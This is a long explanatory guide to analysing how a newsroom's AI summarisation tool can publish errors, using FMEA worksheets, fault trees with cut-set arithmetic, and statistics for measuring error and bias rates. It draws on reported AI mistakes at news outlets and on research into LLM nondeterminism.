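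The editor called an issue major if the student had to reshoot the whole video and minor if only part of it needed reshooting. After talking to the students, she attributed 11 of the 15 major issues and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI.

Four of the 11 major issues concerned a tone that was too positive or promotional, and most of the rest concerned length, clarity or a shortage of facts, so a major issue here is not necessarily a material error. The editor also attributed an error to the AI if it began in an AI draft, even if a student had edited the script afterwards. The students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, or 77%, which is almost exactly the share of all issues that the editor attributed to it, so the counts don't show that videos made with the tool had more problems than videos made without it.

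For an FMEA, the more useful finding is that the students kept these issues in their scripts even though they had to speak the lines aloud and so could hardly have overlooked them. One script included "a little bird told me", although news is supposed to name its sources. When asked why they had kept such phrases, students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool also accepted flawed suggestions. A worksheet should count a person's involvement in drafting as a means of detection only if that person has something specific to check.

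### Checking and editing

McClatchy, an American newspaper group, uses an AI tool to rewrite its journalists' stories for different audiences. In April 2026 the tool produced an article for McClatchy's Sacramento Bee about sexual assault allegations against a congressman. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. McClatchy disputes this account. An executive told CJR that the company's journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later changed it because readers couldn't tell which anonymous witness had made a statement.

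If CJR's account is right, the people best placed to catch this wrong attribution missed it. A reviewer who checks only whether each detail appears in the source can miss such an error, because the detail may be there but belong to someone else. The editing stage therefore needs a row for reviewers checking a claim but not who made it. The later section on human review covers why reviewers miss errors and how many they miss.

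The Daily Beast, an American news site, ran a trial even closer to the illustrative newsroom, using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the trial's guardrails.

### Release and correction

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list in which more than half the books did not exist. Fortune (2025) reports that the freelance writer had used AI for research and not checked the results. He was working for King Features, a syndication company that supplies ready-made sections to newspapers. The Sun-Times told readers that the section had gone into the paper "without review from our editorial team". The fabricated content entered at drafting and reached readers through a route that bypassed editorial review.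 That route existed before anyone used AI on it, so an analyst who looks only at new tools would probably overlook it.

Release can also introduce errors. In September 2026 Cleveland.com published a story under the name of a reporter who had not written it and was on her honeymoon at the time. Tobitt reports that the byline now belongs to the site's "Express Desk", which uses AI tools to help produce content. In its note, the site explained only that it had added the byline in error. A fact-check could have missed the mistake because it was in the byline. This is an example of hazard H5, in which the newsroom cannot establish who wrote a published passage.

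Bristol Live, a British local news site, made a simpler mistake when it published a Facebook post that ended with a chatbot's offer to write more headlines. Anyone who read the whole post first would have noticed.

Corrections can be slow even when a reader finds the error quickly. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* credits a reader with spotting the Poilievre quotation. She replied to the reporter's social media post on 15 April, the day after publication, but the correction did not appear until 1 May. A newsroom worksheet that lists "a reader complains" as its means of detection should also cover complaints sent to places the standards editor does not check.

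Sometimes a newsroom fixes the text without telling anyone. When someone noticed the disputed sentence in the Sacramento Bee, the paper removed it without publishing a correction, so people who had already read it would not learn that it was gone. CJR considers the unannounced removal an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy.

AI assistants may also repeat a claim that journalists have already debunked. Full Fact got false answers from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims. A newsroom can't correct an assistant's answer itself, so it can only publish clear corrections and report the false answers to the companies concerned.

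### How bias enters

Biased text often contains no false sentences, so a worksheet built around false claims can miss the bias. Bias can enter through source selection, retrieval, framing and translation.

A summary depends on whom the reporter interviewed, and shortening the article can worsen any imbalance among those sources. Suppose landlords supply three quarters of the quotations in the illustrative newsroom's housing stories. If the tool keeps only the most prominent quotation from each article, tenants could go unquoted in nearly every summary. For *It's a feature, not a bug*, Sharma interviewed 18 people who work on or study AI in the news. One of them, the consultant David Caswell, describes a "bias of the median", in which language models favour the most common ideas and styles in their training data. That bias could make the imbalance worse still.

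Retrieval introduces bias when software decides which documents the model receives. If the illustrative newsroom let its tool add background from the archive, a search for a district might return mainly old crime reports, and the model would write from those. A related effect appeared when the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet ran a controlled test of personalised news feeds during the 2022 election. The feeds contained slightly more right-wing content, less hard news and a narrower range of topics. Nobody at the paper had intended these changes, though they were small and the software was choosing articles for readers rather than for a model.

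Framing is the choice of emphasis and tone. A model can add its own framing, as the promotional scripts in the student newsroom show, or preserve the framing of its source. Researchers at the University of Florida told Sharma that coverage of Black Lives Matter protesters used verbs such as "ignite" and "erupt" even when the marches were peaceful. A faithful summary would keep those verbs, and the checker would approve it. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. Those answers would pass a check that looked only at accuracy.

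Translation can require details that the original text doesn't specify. The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she", so a tool translating a sentence about a surgeon into English may have to guess the surgeon's gender. Reuters has seen gender bias in translation models, and its AI team is experimenting with better tools, models of its own and a prompt that checks the translated copy for mistakes. The Dutch broadcaster NPO abandoned tools for translating into Arabic and Chinese because they were unreliable. Translation needs its own analysis, as explained in the section on scope, but a reporter can still put a mistranslated interview into an article that the tool then summarises.

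Sharma's interviews show where bias can enter but not how much there is. An editor can check a pronoun against the original, but detecting the missing tenants requires regularly comparing many summaries, using the statistical tests in the section on error rates.

### Why the usual score misleads

A worksheet can soon grow to seventy rows, and a newsroom can't fix everything at once. The traditional way to rank the rows is the risk priority number (RPN). The analyst rates each row from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence and for detection, where 10 means that the failure is very hard to detect. The RPN is the product of the three:

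RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the rows with the highest numbers get attention first. These two rows have invented ratings for the illustrative newsroom:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary of a food recall gives the wrong batch number. | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| A summary contains a clumsy phrase. | 2 | 10 | 6 | 120 |

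The first failure could kill someone and the second mildly irritates readers, but their scores are equal because the formula lets a high occurrence rating make up for a low severity rating.

The underlying mistake is to multiply ranks as if they were quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse. If the newsroom revises its scale to rate a clumsy phrase 3 instead of 2, while keeping every harm in the same order, the phrase scores 180 and moves above the recall even though the hazards haven't changed. Multiplication would make sense if the analyst had real quantities, such as the probability of an error and its average cost.

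The scores are also unevenly spaced. The five highest possible values are 1,000, 900, 810, 800 and 729, so a gap of 70 points may reflect a single step on one scale. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), a journal paper on the car industry's version, calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), written for quality engineers, makes a similar case.

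The detection rating of 6 for the food recall assumes that an editor sees the summary. But recalls are urgent, so the news editor may well label them as breaking, in which case no editor sees the summary. On that route, detection should be rated 10, which raises the RPN to 200. One row with an average rating would hide this difference, so the analyst should give each route its own row.

The American and German car industries' joint handbook has replaced the RPN with a lookup table that combines the three ratings. Sensemore, a company that sells machine-monitoring products, explains that this prevents a high severity from being "multiplied away". A newsroom can get much of the benefit by requiring that every row with a severity of 9 or 10 get either a new safeguard or a written explanation, from a named person, of why it doesn't need one. It can then use occurrence and detection to help order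 the remaining rows.

The ratings still need evidence, especially those for occurrence. In January 2023 the technology site CNET audited 77 stories it had written with an AI tool, after someone pointed out factual errors in one of them. Tobitt reports that CNET corrected 41 of the stories, though only a small number needed substantial changes. An analyst relying on the original complaint alone would have counted one faulty story instead of 41.

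## Building a fault tree for a published error

A fault tree shows which combinations of the failures in the FMEA worksheet can cause harm. It starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and branches down to basic events, which are causes that the analyst does not break down further.

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's later *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* describes the 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on the subject.

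As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a fault tree of a newsroom's generative AI system. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines fault trees with language models, but it tests whether the models can use the trees to diagnose faults in other complex systems. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) is a closer precedent. It includes a simplified fault tree that starts from a patient receiving the wrong treatment. In one branch, a model produces a faulty output and the physicians fail to recognise the error. The newsroom's tree has a similar branch.

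### Choosing the top event

Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event that is too general makes the tree unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. "The newsroom harms someone" is too general because it could have almost any cause, and "a summary wrongly reports that police charged a councillor" is too specific because it covers only one story. A few well-chosen events can cover a large system. Three trees, with top events such as the accidental ignition of a motor, gave engineers an overview of the whole Minuteman missile.

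For the illustrative newsroom, the top event is "a summary with a material error is published". It can happen each time the publishing software releases a summary, which is 200 times a day. Phone notifications need a separate tree because the tool shortens them after the editor approves the summary.

### Working down through the gates

The analyst now looks for the immediate causes of the top event, one step at a time. A published summary can contain a material error because the tool's stored copy of the article was already wrong, or because an error arose in drafting and got through the checks. Either cause is enough, so an OR gate joins them.

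The first branch can stop there, at a basic event called "source wrong". It covers both a reporter's mistake and an outdated copy of an article that the reporter has since corrected. The tool might leave out the incorrect detail, or the editor might know the facts, but the analyst should not count on either. Vesely and colleagues call this the "No Miracles" rule. If a component would pass a fault along when working normally, the analyst assumes it works normally.

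The same rule requires more detail in the drafting branch. The checker and the editor are there to stop drafting errors, so the tree has to show how an error gets past both. An AND gate joins three events that must all happen: the draft contains an error, the checker misses it, and no editor catches it. The third event needs its own OR gate because it can happen in two ways. Either the item was breaking news and skipped the editor, or the editor reviewed it and missed the error.

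- **A summary with a material error is published** (OR)
  - Source wrong
  - A drafting error gets through (AND)
    - Draft error
    - Checker misses
    - No editor catches the error (OR)
      - Editor skipped
      - Editor misses

Each event beneath an OR gate is a more specific version of the event above it, whereas the events beneath an AND gate jointly cause it. Reviewers can use this distinction to find omissions in someone else's tree. For example, a faulty draft is not a kind of published error, so if "draft error" appears directly beneath the top event's OR gate, the analyst has left out the checks.

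The breaking-news rule is working as intended when it lets a story skip the editor, so "Editor skipped" is not a failure. A fault tree can still include it, because Vesely and colleagues use "fault" more broadly than "failure" and have a symbol for events expected in normal operation.

The other events also need careful wording. "Checker misses" means that the checker passes an error when the draft contains one. The share of all drafts that the checker wrongly passes is a different figure and would be much smaller, because most drafts are sound. Similarly, "editor misses" covers only errors that the checker has already passed, which may be harder to spot than errors in general.

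### Finding the minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. Simple algebra finds these sets, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND. Let *S* stand for source wrong, *D* for draft error, *C* for checker misses, *B* for editor skipped (the bypass) and *E* for editor misses. The top event *T* is then

*T* = *S* + *D*·*C*·(*B* + *E*) = *S* + *D*·*C*·*B* + *D*·*C*·*E*

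Each term in the last expression is a minimal cut set:

- {source wrong}
- {draft error, checker misses, editor skipped}
- {draft error, checker misses, editor misses}

The combination {source wrong, draft error} also produces a published error, but it is not minimal because a wrong source is enough by itself.

For breaking news, the set {draft error, checker misses, editor skipped} is correct only if a warning from the checker holds the item back, and the newsroom may never have decided whether it should. If the software releases the item despite a warning, the checker gives no protection on this route, and the set shrinks to {draft error, editor skipped}. The calculation below assumes that a warning always stops the error on both routes.

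Engineers sometimes require that no single failure can bring a system down, which means the tree must have no cut set with only one event. The newsroom's tree has one, {source wrong}. The news editor checks articles before publishing them, so if the analyst extended the tree upstream, "source wrong" might become {reporter makes an error, news editor misses it}. The size of a cut set therefore depends partly on where the analyst stopped. But the single-event set still shows that neither the checker nor the summaries editor is responsible for catching errors in the article itself.

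The analyst can also invert the tree to find what would guarantee that no error is published. The newsroom would have to prevent every source error. It would also have to prevent every draft error, make sure the checker never misses one, or send every item to an editor who never misses one. All three solutions require preventing source errors, so improving drafting, checking or editing cannot be enough alone.

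### The baseline calculation

These invented values apply to each item:

| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Source wrong | 0.002 |
| Draft error | 0.03 |
| Checker misses | 0.4 |
| Editor skipped | 0.05 |
| Editor misses | 0.2 |

The section on error rates explains how a newsroom could estimate the 0.03. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, so that one does not make another more or less likely, which is doubtful for two checks on the same text. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn that AI agents built on the same model tend to fail together. The section on human review and automated checks works out the effect.

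At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. At an OR gate, the analyst adds them and subtracts the overlap, to avoid counting the same items twice. Working up from the bottom of the tree gives:

- No editor catches the error: 0.05 + 0.2 − (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.24
- A drafting error gets through: 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.00288
- A summary with a material error is published: 0.002 + 0.00288 − (0.002 × 0.00288) ≈ 0.0049

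Multiplying the unrounded result by 200 items gives 0.97 errors a day. If errors in different items are also independent, the newsroom publishes at least one error on about 62% of days.

A quicker method is to add the probabilities of the cut sets, which gives 0.002 + 0.0006 + 0.0024 = 0.0050, or one error a day. This slightly overstates the risk because it ignores the overlaps. Vesely and colleagues say the overstatement is no more than about 10% when the probabilities are below 0.1, and here it is under 3%.

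This calculation uses a simpler failure model than engineers use for most equipment. They often give a pump a failure rate per hour because it can corrode while idle. A probability per item suits the drafting tool better because the tool has a chance of error each time it writes.

### Which change would help most

The next table shows the effect of improving each part of the illustrative newsroom. The second column gives the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing the event. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the events appear together in cut sets.

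| Basic event | Share of published errors | Errors a day if halved | Errors a day if eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft error | 60% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Checker misses | 60% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Editor misses | 48% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Source wrong | 40% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Editor skipped | 12% | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Eliminating source errors would cut published errors from 0.97 to 0.58 a day, even though only one article in 500 has a source error. Abolishing the breaking-news bypass, which looks like the more obvious weakness, would cut them only to 0.88.

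The counts over 1,000 days show why. The newsroom handles 10,000 breaking items in that time, and 300 of the drafts contain an error. The checker stops 180 of these, and the newsroom publishes the other 120. An editor who reviewed all 120 would catch 96, so abolishing the bypass would prevent 96 errors. Over the same period, 400 summaries repeat an error from their source. Neither check is designed to stop these errors, so eliminating them would remove almost 400 from the total.

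The bypass is still worth addressing. A breaking item has a 1.4% chance of containing a material error when published, about three times the 0.44% for an item that an editor reviews. The tree also gives every material error the same weight, although a wrong batch number in an urgent food recall could kill someone. And a newsroom can abolish the bypass by changing a rule, but it can never eliminate source errors completely. It is therefore fairer to compare abolishing the bypass with a partial cut in source errors, and a cut of about a quarter would prevent as many published errors.

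A newsroom that handles many stories does not necessarily have to let some bypass the editor. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that a person checks every one of more than 200 stories a day on which AI is used. A fault tree for that workflow would not need "editor skipped" but would still need the other four basic events.

### If the numbers are doubtful

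In a fault tree evaluation, Vesely and colleagues write, "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)". They suggest trying a high and a low value for each uncertain event. The analyst can leave an event alone if the result barely changes, but needs better data or a more detailed branch if it changes a lot.

Eliminating source errors still prevents more published errors than abolishing the bypass under several tests of this kind. Abolishing the bypass would prevent more only if source errors were less than a quarter as common as assumed. Even if the checker missed everything, abolishing the bypass would prevent only 0.24 errors a day, compared with about 0.4 from eliminating source errors. If the software ignored warnings on breaking items, the baseline would rise to 1.15 errors a day, and abolishing the bypass would prevent 0.28 of them.

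The ranking reverses if more than about 12.5% of drafts contain a material error. That rate is high but possible for a poor tool or a difficult task, so the draft error rate deserves more effort than the others.

The cut sets do not depend on the rates. A wrong article gets past both checks, and only the checker can stop a draft error in breaking news. A newsroom can act on these findings before measuring any rates. The final total is much less reliable, and a later section covers the doubts about using it as a forecast.

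### Replacing "the model fails"

Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify and specify most kinds of failure in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider this a poor fit for large language models without significant adaptation. For a fault tree, much of the adaptation is choosing the basic events. "The model fails" is too broad to be a basic event, and even "draft error" combines mistakes that need different remedies.

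The typology of errors in *Where did you get that?* (2025) offers a starting point. It separates errors about what happened, who or what was involved, and circumstances such as time and place from claims that do not appear in the source at all. In a summary about the councillor, these might be "charged" instead of "questioned", another councillor's name, the wrong day, and an invented police search. The tree also needs omissions, which the typology does not cover because it classifies only statements that are in the summary.

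The distinction matters because different errors need different checks. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a test set in which accurate and false summaries differ by only a few words. A checker that measures overall similarity between summary and source could easily pass the false ones.

Suppose the illustrative newsroom splits its 3% draft error rate into three types. For simplicity, each faulty draft has only one type of error, and the editor misses 20% of each type.

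| Type of draft error | Share of drafts | Checker misses | Published errors in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, date or number | 1.5% | 10% | 72 |
| Overstated certainty or wrong attribution | 1.0% | 60% | 288 |
| Missing context | 0.5% | 90% | 216 |
| All types | 3.0% | 40% | 576 |

Errors in names, dates and numbers account for half the faulty drafts but only an eighth of the published drafting errors. If the vendor releases a model that halves these errors, the overall draft error rate falls by a quarter. The original tree would predict that published drafting errors also fall by a quarter, from 576 to 432. The split tree gives 540, a fall of only 6%, because the new model mostly prevents errors that the checker was already catching.

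AI tools can also make less obvious errors more often than obvious ones. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy. They found at least one hallucination in 30% of outputs. In most of these hallucinations, the tools described sources in ways the documents did not support or turned someone's attributed opinion into a general statement, rather than inventing names or numbers. A fault tree that listed only invented facts would have left out most of these errors.

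The rate also varied by tool, from 13% for NotebookLM to 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini. These are 2025 products, and a hallucination is not always a material error, so the figures can't replace the newsroom's 3%. But they show that a basic event should specify the tool and the task, as in "the drafting tool overstates certainty when summarising a court report". It should also specify the model version and prompt. Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever any configuration change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

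Evidence from another field supports separating errors by cause. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) examined 141 failed attempts by an AI agent to answer questions about proteins. About a third resulted from problems in the workflow, such as reasoning that was cut short, and the rest from flawed knowledge of the subject. A developer who saw only a single accuracy score would not know which problem to work on. False factual premises were the hardest errors to repair because later steps built on them.

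### When a draft is wrong in several ways

A summary can be wrong in several ways at once, whereas a valve can't fail both open and closed at the same time. In the EBU study of AI assistants, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, 20% had major accuracy problems, and 45% had at least one significant issue of any kind. Since 31% and 20% add up to 51%, at least 6% of answers must have had both problems. At rates this high, the analyst can't ignore the overlap. The analyst also can't assume that the two problems are independent, because the published totals don't show how often they occurred together.

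Multiple errors also complicate the checks. Suppose a draft gives the councillor's age wrongly and omits "as a witness". The checker flags the age, and the editor corrects it but approves the summary without noticing the omission. According to the original tree, this summary should be safe, because the checker did not miss the faulty draft. The analyst can fix this by giving each type of error its own branch, with separate events for the checker missing that error and the editor missing it.

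### A separate tree for bias

Bias may be visible only across many summaries, so splitting the draft error will not bring it into the tree. Bias is also a matter of degree, and Vesely and colleagues point out that even a valve that opens partway is hard to model as a simple event. The analyst therefore has to choose a threshold for bias and a period over which to measure it.

For the illustrative newsroom's housing coverage, the top event could be "in a calendar month, summaries report tenants' views less than half as often as the articles do". If 60% of articles report tenants' views, the event occurs when fewer than 30% of summaries do. An AND gate beneath it could join "the tool drops tenants' views too often" and "nobody notices and corrects the pattern during the month". The second cause could then be divided into "nobody compares the summaries with the articles" and "someone compares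 too few to detect the difference".

This tree does not include the automated checker or the summaries editor as safeguards, because both examine one item at a time. The threshold is still a judgement, since 29% is hardly worse than 31%. The newsroom should choose it before looking at the results.

### What the tree leaves out

Loops are hard to draw in a fault tree because its causes lead in one direction, up to the top event. In a newsroom, for example, a false summary can enter the archive, a reporter can rely on it a month later, and the new article can become a wrong source for another summary. "Source wrong" is then partly a result of the top event, but the calculation treats its probability as fixed. *SoK* (2026) describes a similar loop within AI systems that search for information in several rounds, where a fabricated claim from one round can shape the next search and make the error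 stronger.

Fault trees also handle timing poorly, as *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) acknowledges while recommending them for ethical failures in AI. The newsroom's tree counts an error that stays online for two minutes the same as one that stays for a week. A special AND gate can require events to happen in a particular order, but the analyst must first realise that the order matters. Vesely and colleagues give the example of General Beauregard, who sent an officer three successive versions of a message during the American Civil War. Every messenger arrived, but in the wrong order, which affected the battle even though nothing had failed.

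Analysts can also easily miss harm that occurs when nothing has failed, as in the earlier example of the outdated article. "Source wrong" covers that case, but the label doesn't show that the drafting tool receives no notice when an article changes. To find that gap, the analyst has to trace what information each person and tool receives, and when.

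## Estimating error rates when the same input gives different outputs

The fault tree calculation used an invented rate of 3% for drafts with a material error. A real newsroom would have to measure that rate by checking a sample of drafts against the articles they summarize. Each draft is only one of the summaries the tool could have written from that article, so the analyst needs to know why outputs vary before deciding what to test.

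### Why the same article gives different summaries

Much of the variation comes from the weighted random draw that picks each token. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but some variation remains. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes sending an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. The first 102 tokens were the same in every response, but then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on the ones before it, so a harmless difference can lead to more differences later in the response.

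The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes different customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The newsroom's summary can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's server is. The rounding differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the choice of token only when the two top scores are very close.

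The effect is also erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batches that differed in size or content. The output changed only in the batch of eight, starting at the 58th token. In the batches of 32 and 128, it was the same as when the prompt was run alone. The test shows that such changes can happen, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often.

Outputs can vary in accuracy as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size at temperature zero. For one reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9%. Running the model's calculations with more digits removed nearly all of this variation.

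Engineers can also fix the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, the model ran slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. A newsroom that runs its own model could use such an option, but one that rents a model can use it only if the vendor offers it. Identical outputs make errors easier to investigate, but they don't make errors less likely.

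Sometimes the input has changed without anyone noticing. If the illustrative newsroom's prompt includes the time of day or background from the archive, the tool receives a different prompt at noon than at nine, even for the same article.

The model itself can also change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study of how consistently models answer easy questions, had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was routing requests for it to its successor. A newsroom in that position could see the same model name in its settings while a different model wrote its summaries.

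### Between random failure and a fixed bug

Engineers usually treat hardware failures as random. Two identical pumps wear out at different times, so engineers estimate a failure rate from the records of many pumps. Software faults are systematic, meaning the same input under the same conditions triggers the same bug every time until someone fixes it. A generative component can fail in both ways. The illustrative newsroom's tool might confuse two councillors with the same surname every time it summarises one article, but drop "alleged" from another in only one run out of ten.

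Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, which differed in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then used the six answers to each question to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. This estimate averaged 85.8% for the same five models.

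Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half came from questions it got wrong only some of the time. The split varied between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did so 92.4% of the time because it failed mostly on the same few questions, so asking again would rarely help with its errors. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna was much less predictable. It answered 85.4% of questions correctly at least once in four tries but only 60.9% correctly all four times, so asking again would often help.

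Error rates also depend on a model's settings. Astra's score for 16 correct answers fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at its lowest tested level of reasoning effort. A newsroom that reduced the effort to save money would have to measure its error rate again.

Many failures depended on small details of the question. When one of the top 12 models made an error in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one of them. Different models often failed the same question, and in one group Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models did. Using one model to check another's work may therefore miss errors, as the next section explains.

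These scores don't measure error rates in everyday work. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, whereas a tool that summarises text doesn't have to read pictures. But the top nine models scored only 83% to 97% on the text-only groups. In 8% of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or missed a change to a well-known puzzle. A summary tool could make a similar mistake with a court ruling that departs from the usual outcome.

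### What 300 drafts can establish

Suppose the illustrative newsroom picks 300 recent articles at random, runs each through the tool once and finds nine drafts with a material error. The estimated rate is 3%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%. Nine or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.4%, and nine or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were 5.6%.

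With those two rates in the fault tree, the newsroom publishes between 0.67 and 1.47 errors a day, with a central estimate of 0.97. The real uncertainty is wider because the other probabilities in the tree are also estimates. Even so, 300 drafts are enough for some decisions. The earlier comparison favoured eliminating source errors over abolishing the breaking-news bypass unless more than about 12.5% of drafts were wrong, and the whole interval for the draft error rate is well below that.

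A test with no errors is easy to overrate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* drafts are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Even with no errors in 300 drafts, the true error rate could therefore still be about 1%, or two faulty drafts a day. Kelly and colleagues are similarly cautious about perfect scores. They estimate that several models had a 100% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right in each of the 136 groups, but they give an interval of 97.3% to 100% for that score.

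The calculation also applies to each type of story separately. If the 300 articles include only five court reports, and all five summaries are sound, the error rate for court reports could still be as high as 45%. A newsroom most worried about libel should test extra court reports and calculate their error rate separately.

Demonstrating a very low error rate requires checking many drafts. Showing that fewer than one draft in 1,000 is wrong takes about 2,995 drafts without an error. That is 15 days of the illustrative newsroom's output, and checking it at five minutes a draft would take about 250 hours. One error raises the requirement to about 4,740 drafts. A good tool could easily fail the zero-error test. If its true error rate were one in 2,000, half the allowed maximum, it would have only a 22% chance of producing 2,995 drafts without an error.

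### New articles and repeat runs

The newsroom could also produce 300 drafts by running 30 articles ten times each. This looks cheaper because the staff have fewer articles to read, but it gives less information about the error rate. With *k* runs per article, the equivalent number of separate articles is

*N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the total number of drafts and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in different runs of the same article. If the tool gets an article either always right or always wrong, *ρ* is 1 and the 300 drafts are worth only 30. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 55. They are worth the full 300 only if an error in one run says nothing about the next.

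The three patterns below all have an average error rate of 3%, so one run per article is not enough to distinguish them. Running each article in the original sample a second time would show which pattern is closest.

| Pattern of errors | Articles wrong in both runs | Articles wrong in one run |
|---|---|---|
| The tool always fails on 3% of articles and never on the rest. | 9 | 0 |
| Half the errors are of the first kind and half are random. | about 5 | about 9 |
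| The tool has a 3% chance of failing on any article. | fewer than 1 | about 17 |

Repeat runs are most useful for investigating a particular article. If the tool gets an article wrong in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have an 11% chance. So one good draft after a prompt change is weak evidence that the change worked.

Different answers across runs can also show that a model is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, as Astra's repeated failures on the same questions show.

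As a compromise, the newsroom could enlarge its test by changing names, dates and the order of paragraphs in real articles. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 between a top model's results on related questions. By the formula above, 300 answers to 75 groups of four such questions would provide about as much information as answers to 188 to 236 unrelated questions. These results come from short puzzles, however, and may not carry over to news.

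A sensible plan for the illustrative newsroom is to run 300 new articles once each to estimate the error rate, then run them all again to see how often the errors recur. It could run the nine failures, and a few articles where an error would be especially harmful, ten times each. It should exclude those extra runs from the main estimate because it chose the articles for being difficult or dangerous.

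If the vendor releases a new model, the newsroom can run both versions on the same articles and look only at those where one version is right and the other is wrong. Ordinary variation between runs will produce some of these differences, but about equally in each direction. If the new version is right on two of these articles and wrong on ten, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time if the two versions were equally accurate.

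### Bias as a difference in rates

A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups of people. The newsroom can look for this by comparing, for example, summaries of court stories about local and foreign defendants. For a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time (80% power), the number of summaries needed in each group is approximately

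*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. Telling 3% from 5% takes about 1,500 summaries per group. With 300 per group, the newsroom would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, so finding no significant difference would be poor evidence of fairness. If each group appeared in five court stories a day, collecting 1,500 would take 300 days, and the vendor might well replace the model in the meantime.

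Larger differences in common events are much easier to detect. In the earlier housing example, 60% of articles reported tenants' views, and the concern was that fewer than 30% of summaries would. About 40 articles and 40 summaries are enough to tell 60% from 30%. A monthly check for missing tenants' views is therefore realistic, unlike one for a small difference in libel risk.

Error rates may differ between groups for reasons other than prejudice. Stories about foreign defendants, for instance, might involve more complicated cases, which would be harder to summarise whoever the defendant was. The newsroom can control for this by changing only the defendant's name and nationality in the same article, but it needs many such pairs of articles. Small changes to a question were enough to make models fail in *Humanity's First Exam*, so one pair with a good summary and a bad one doesn't demonstrate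 prejudice.

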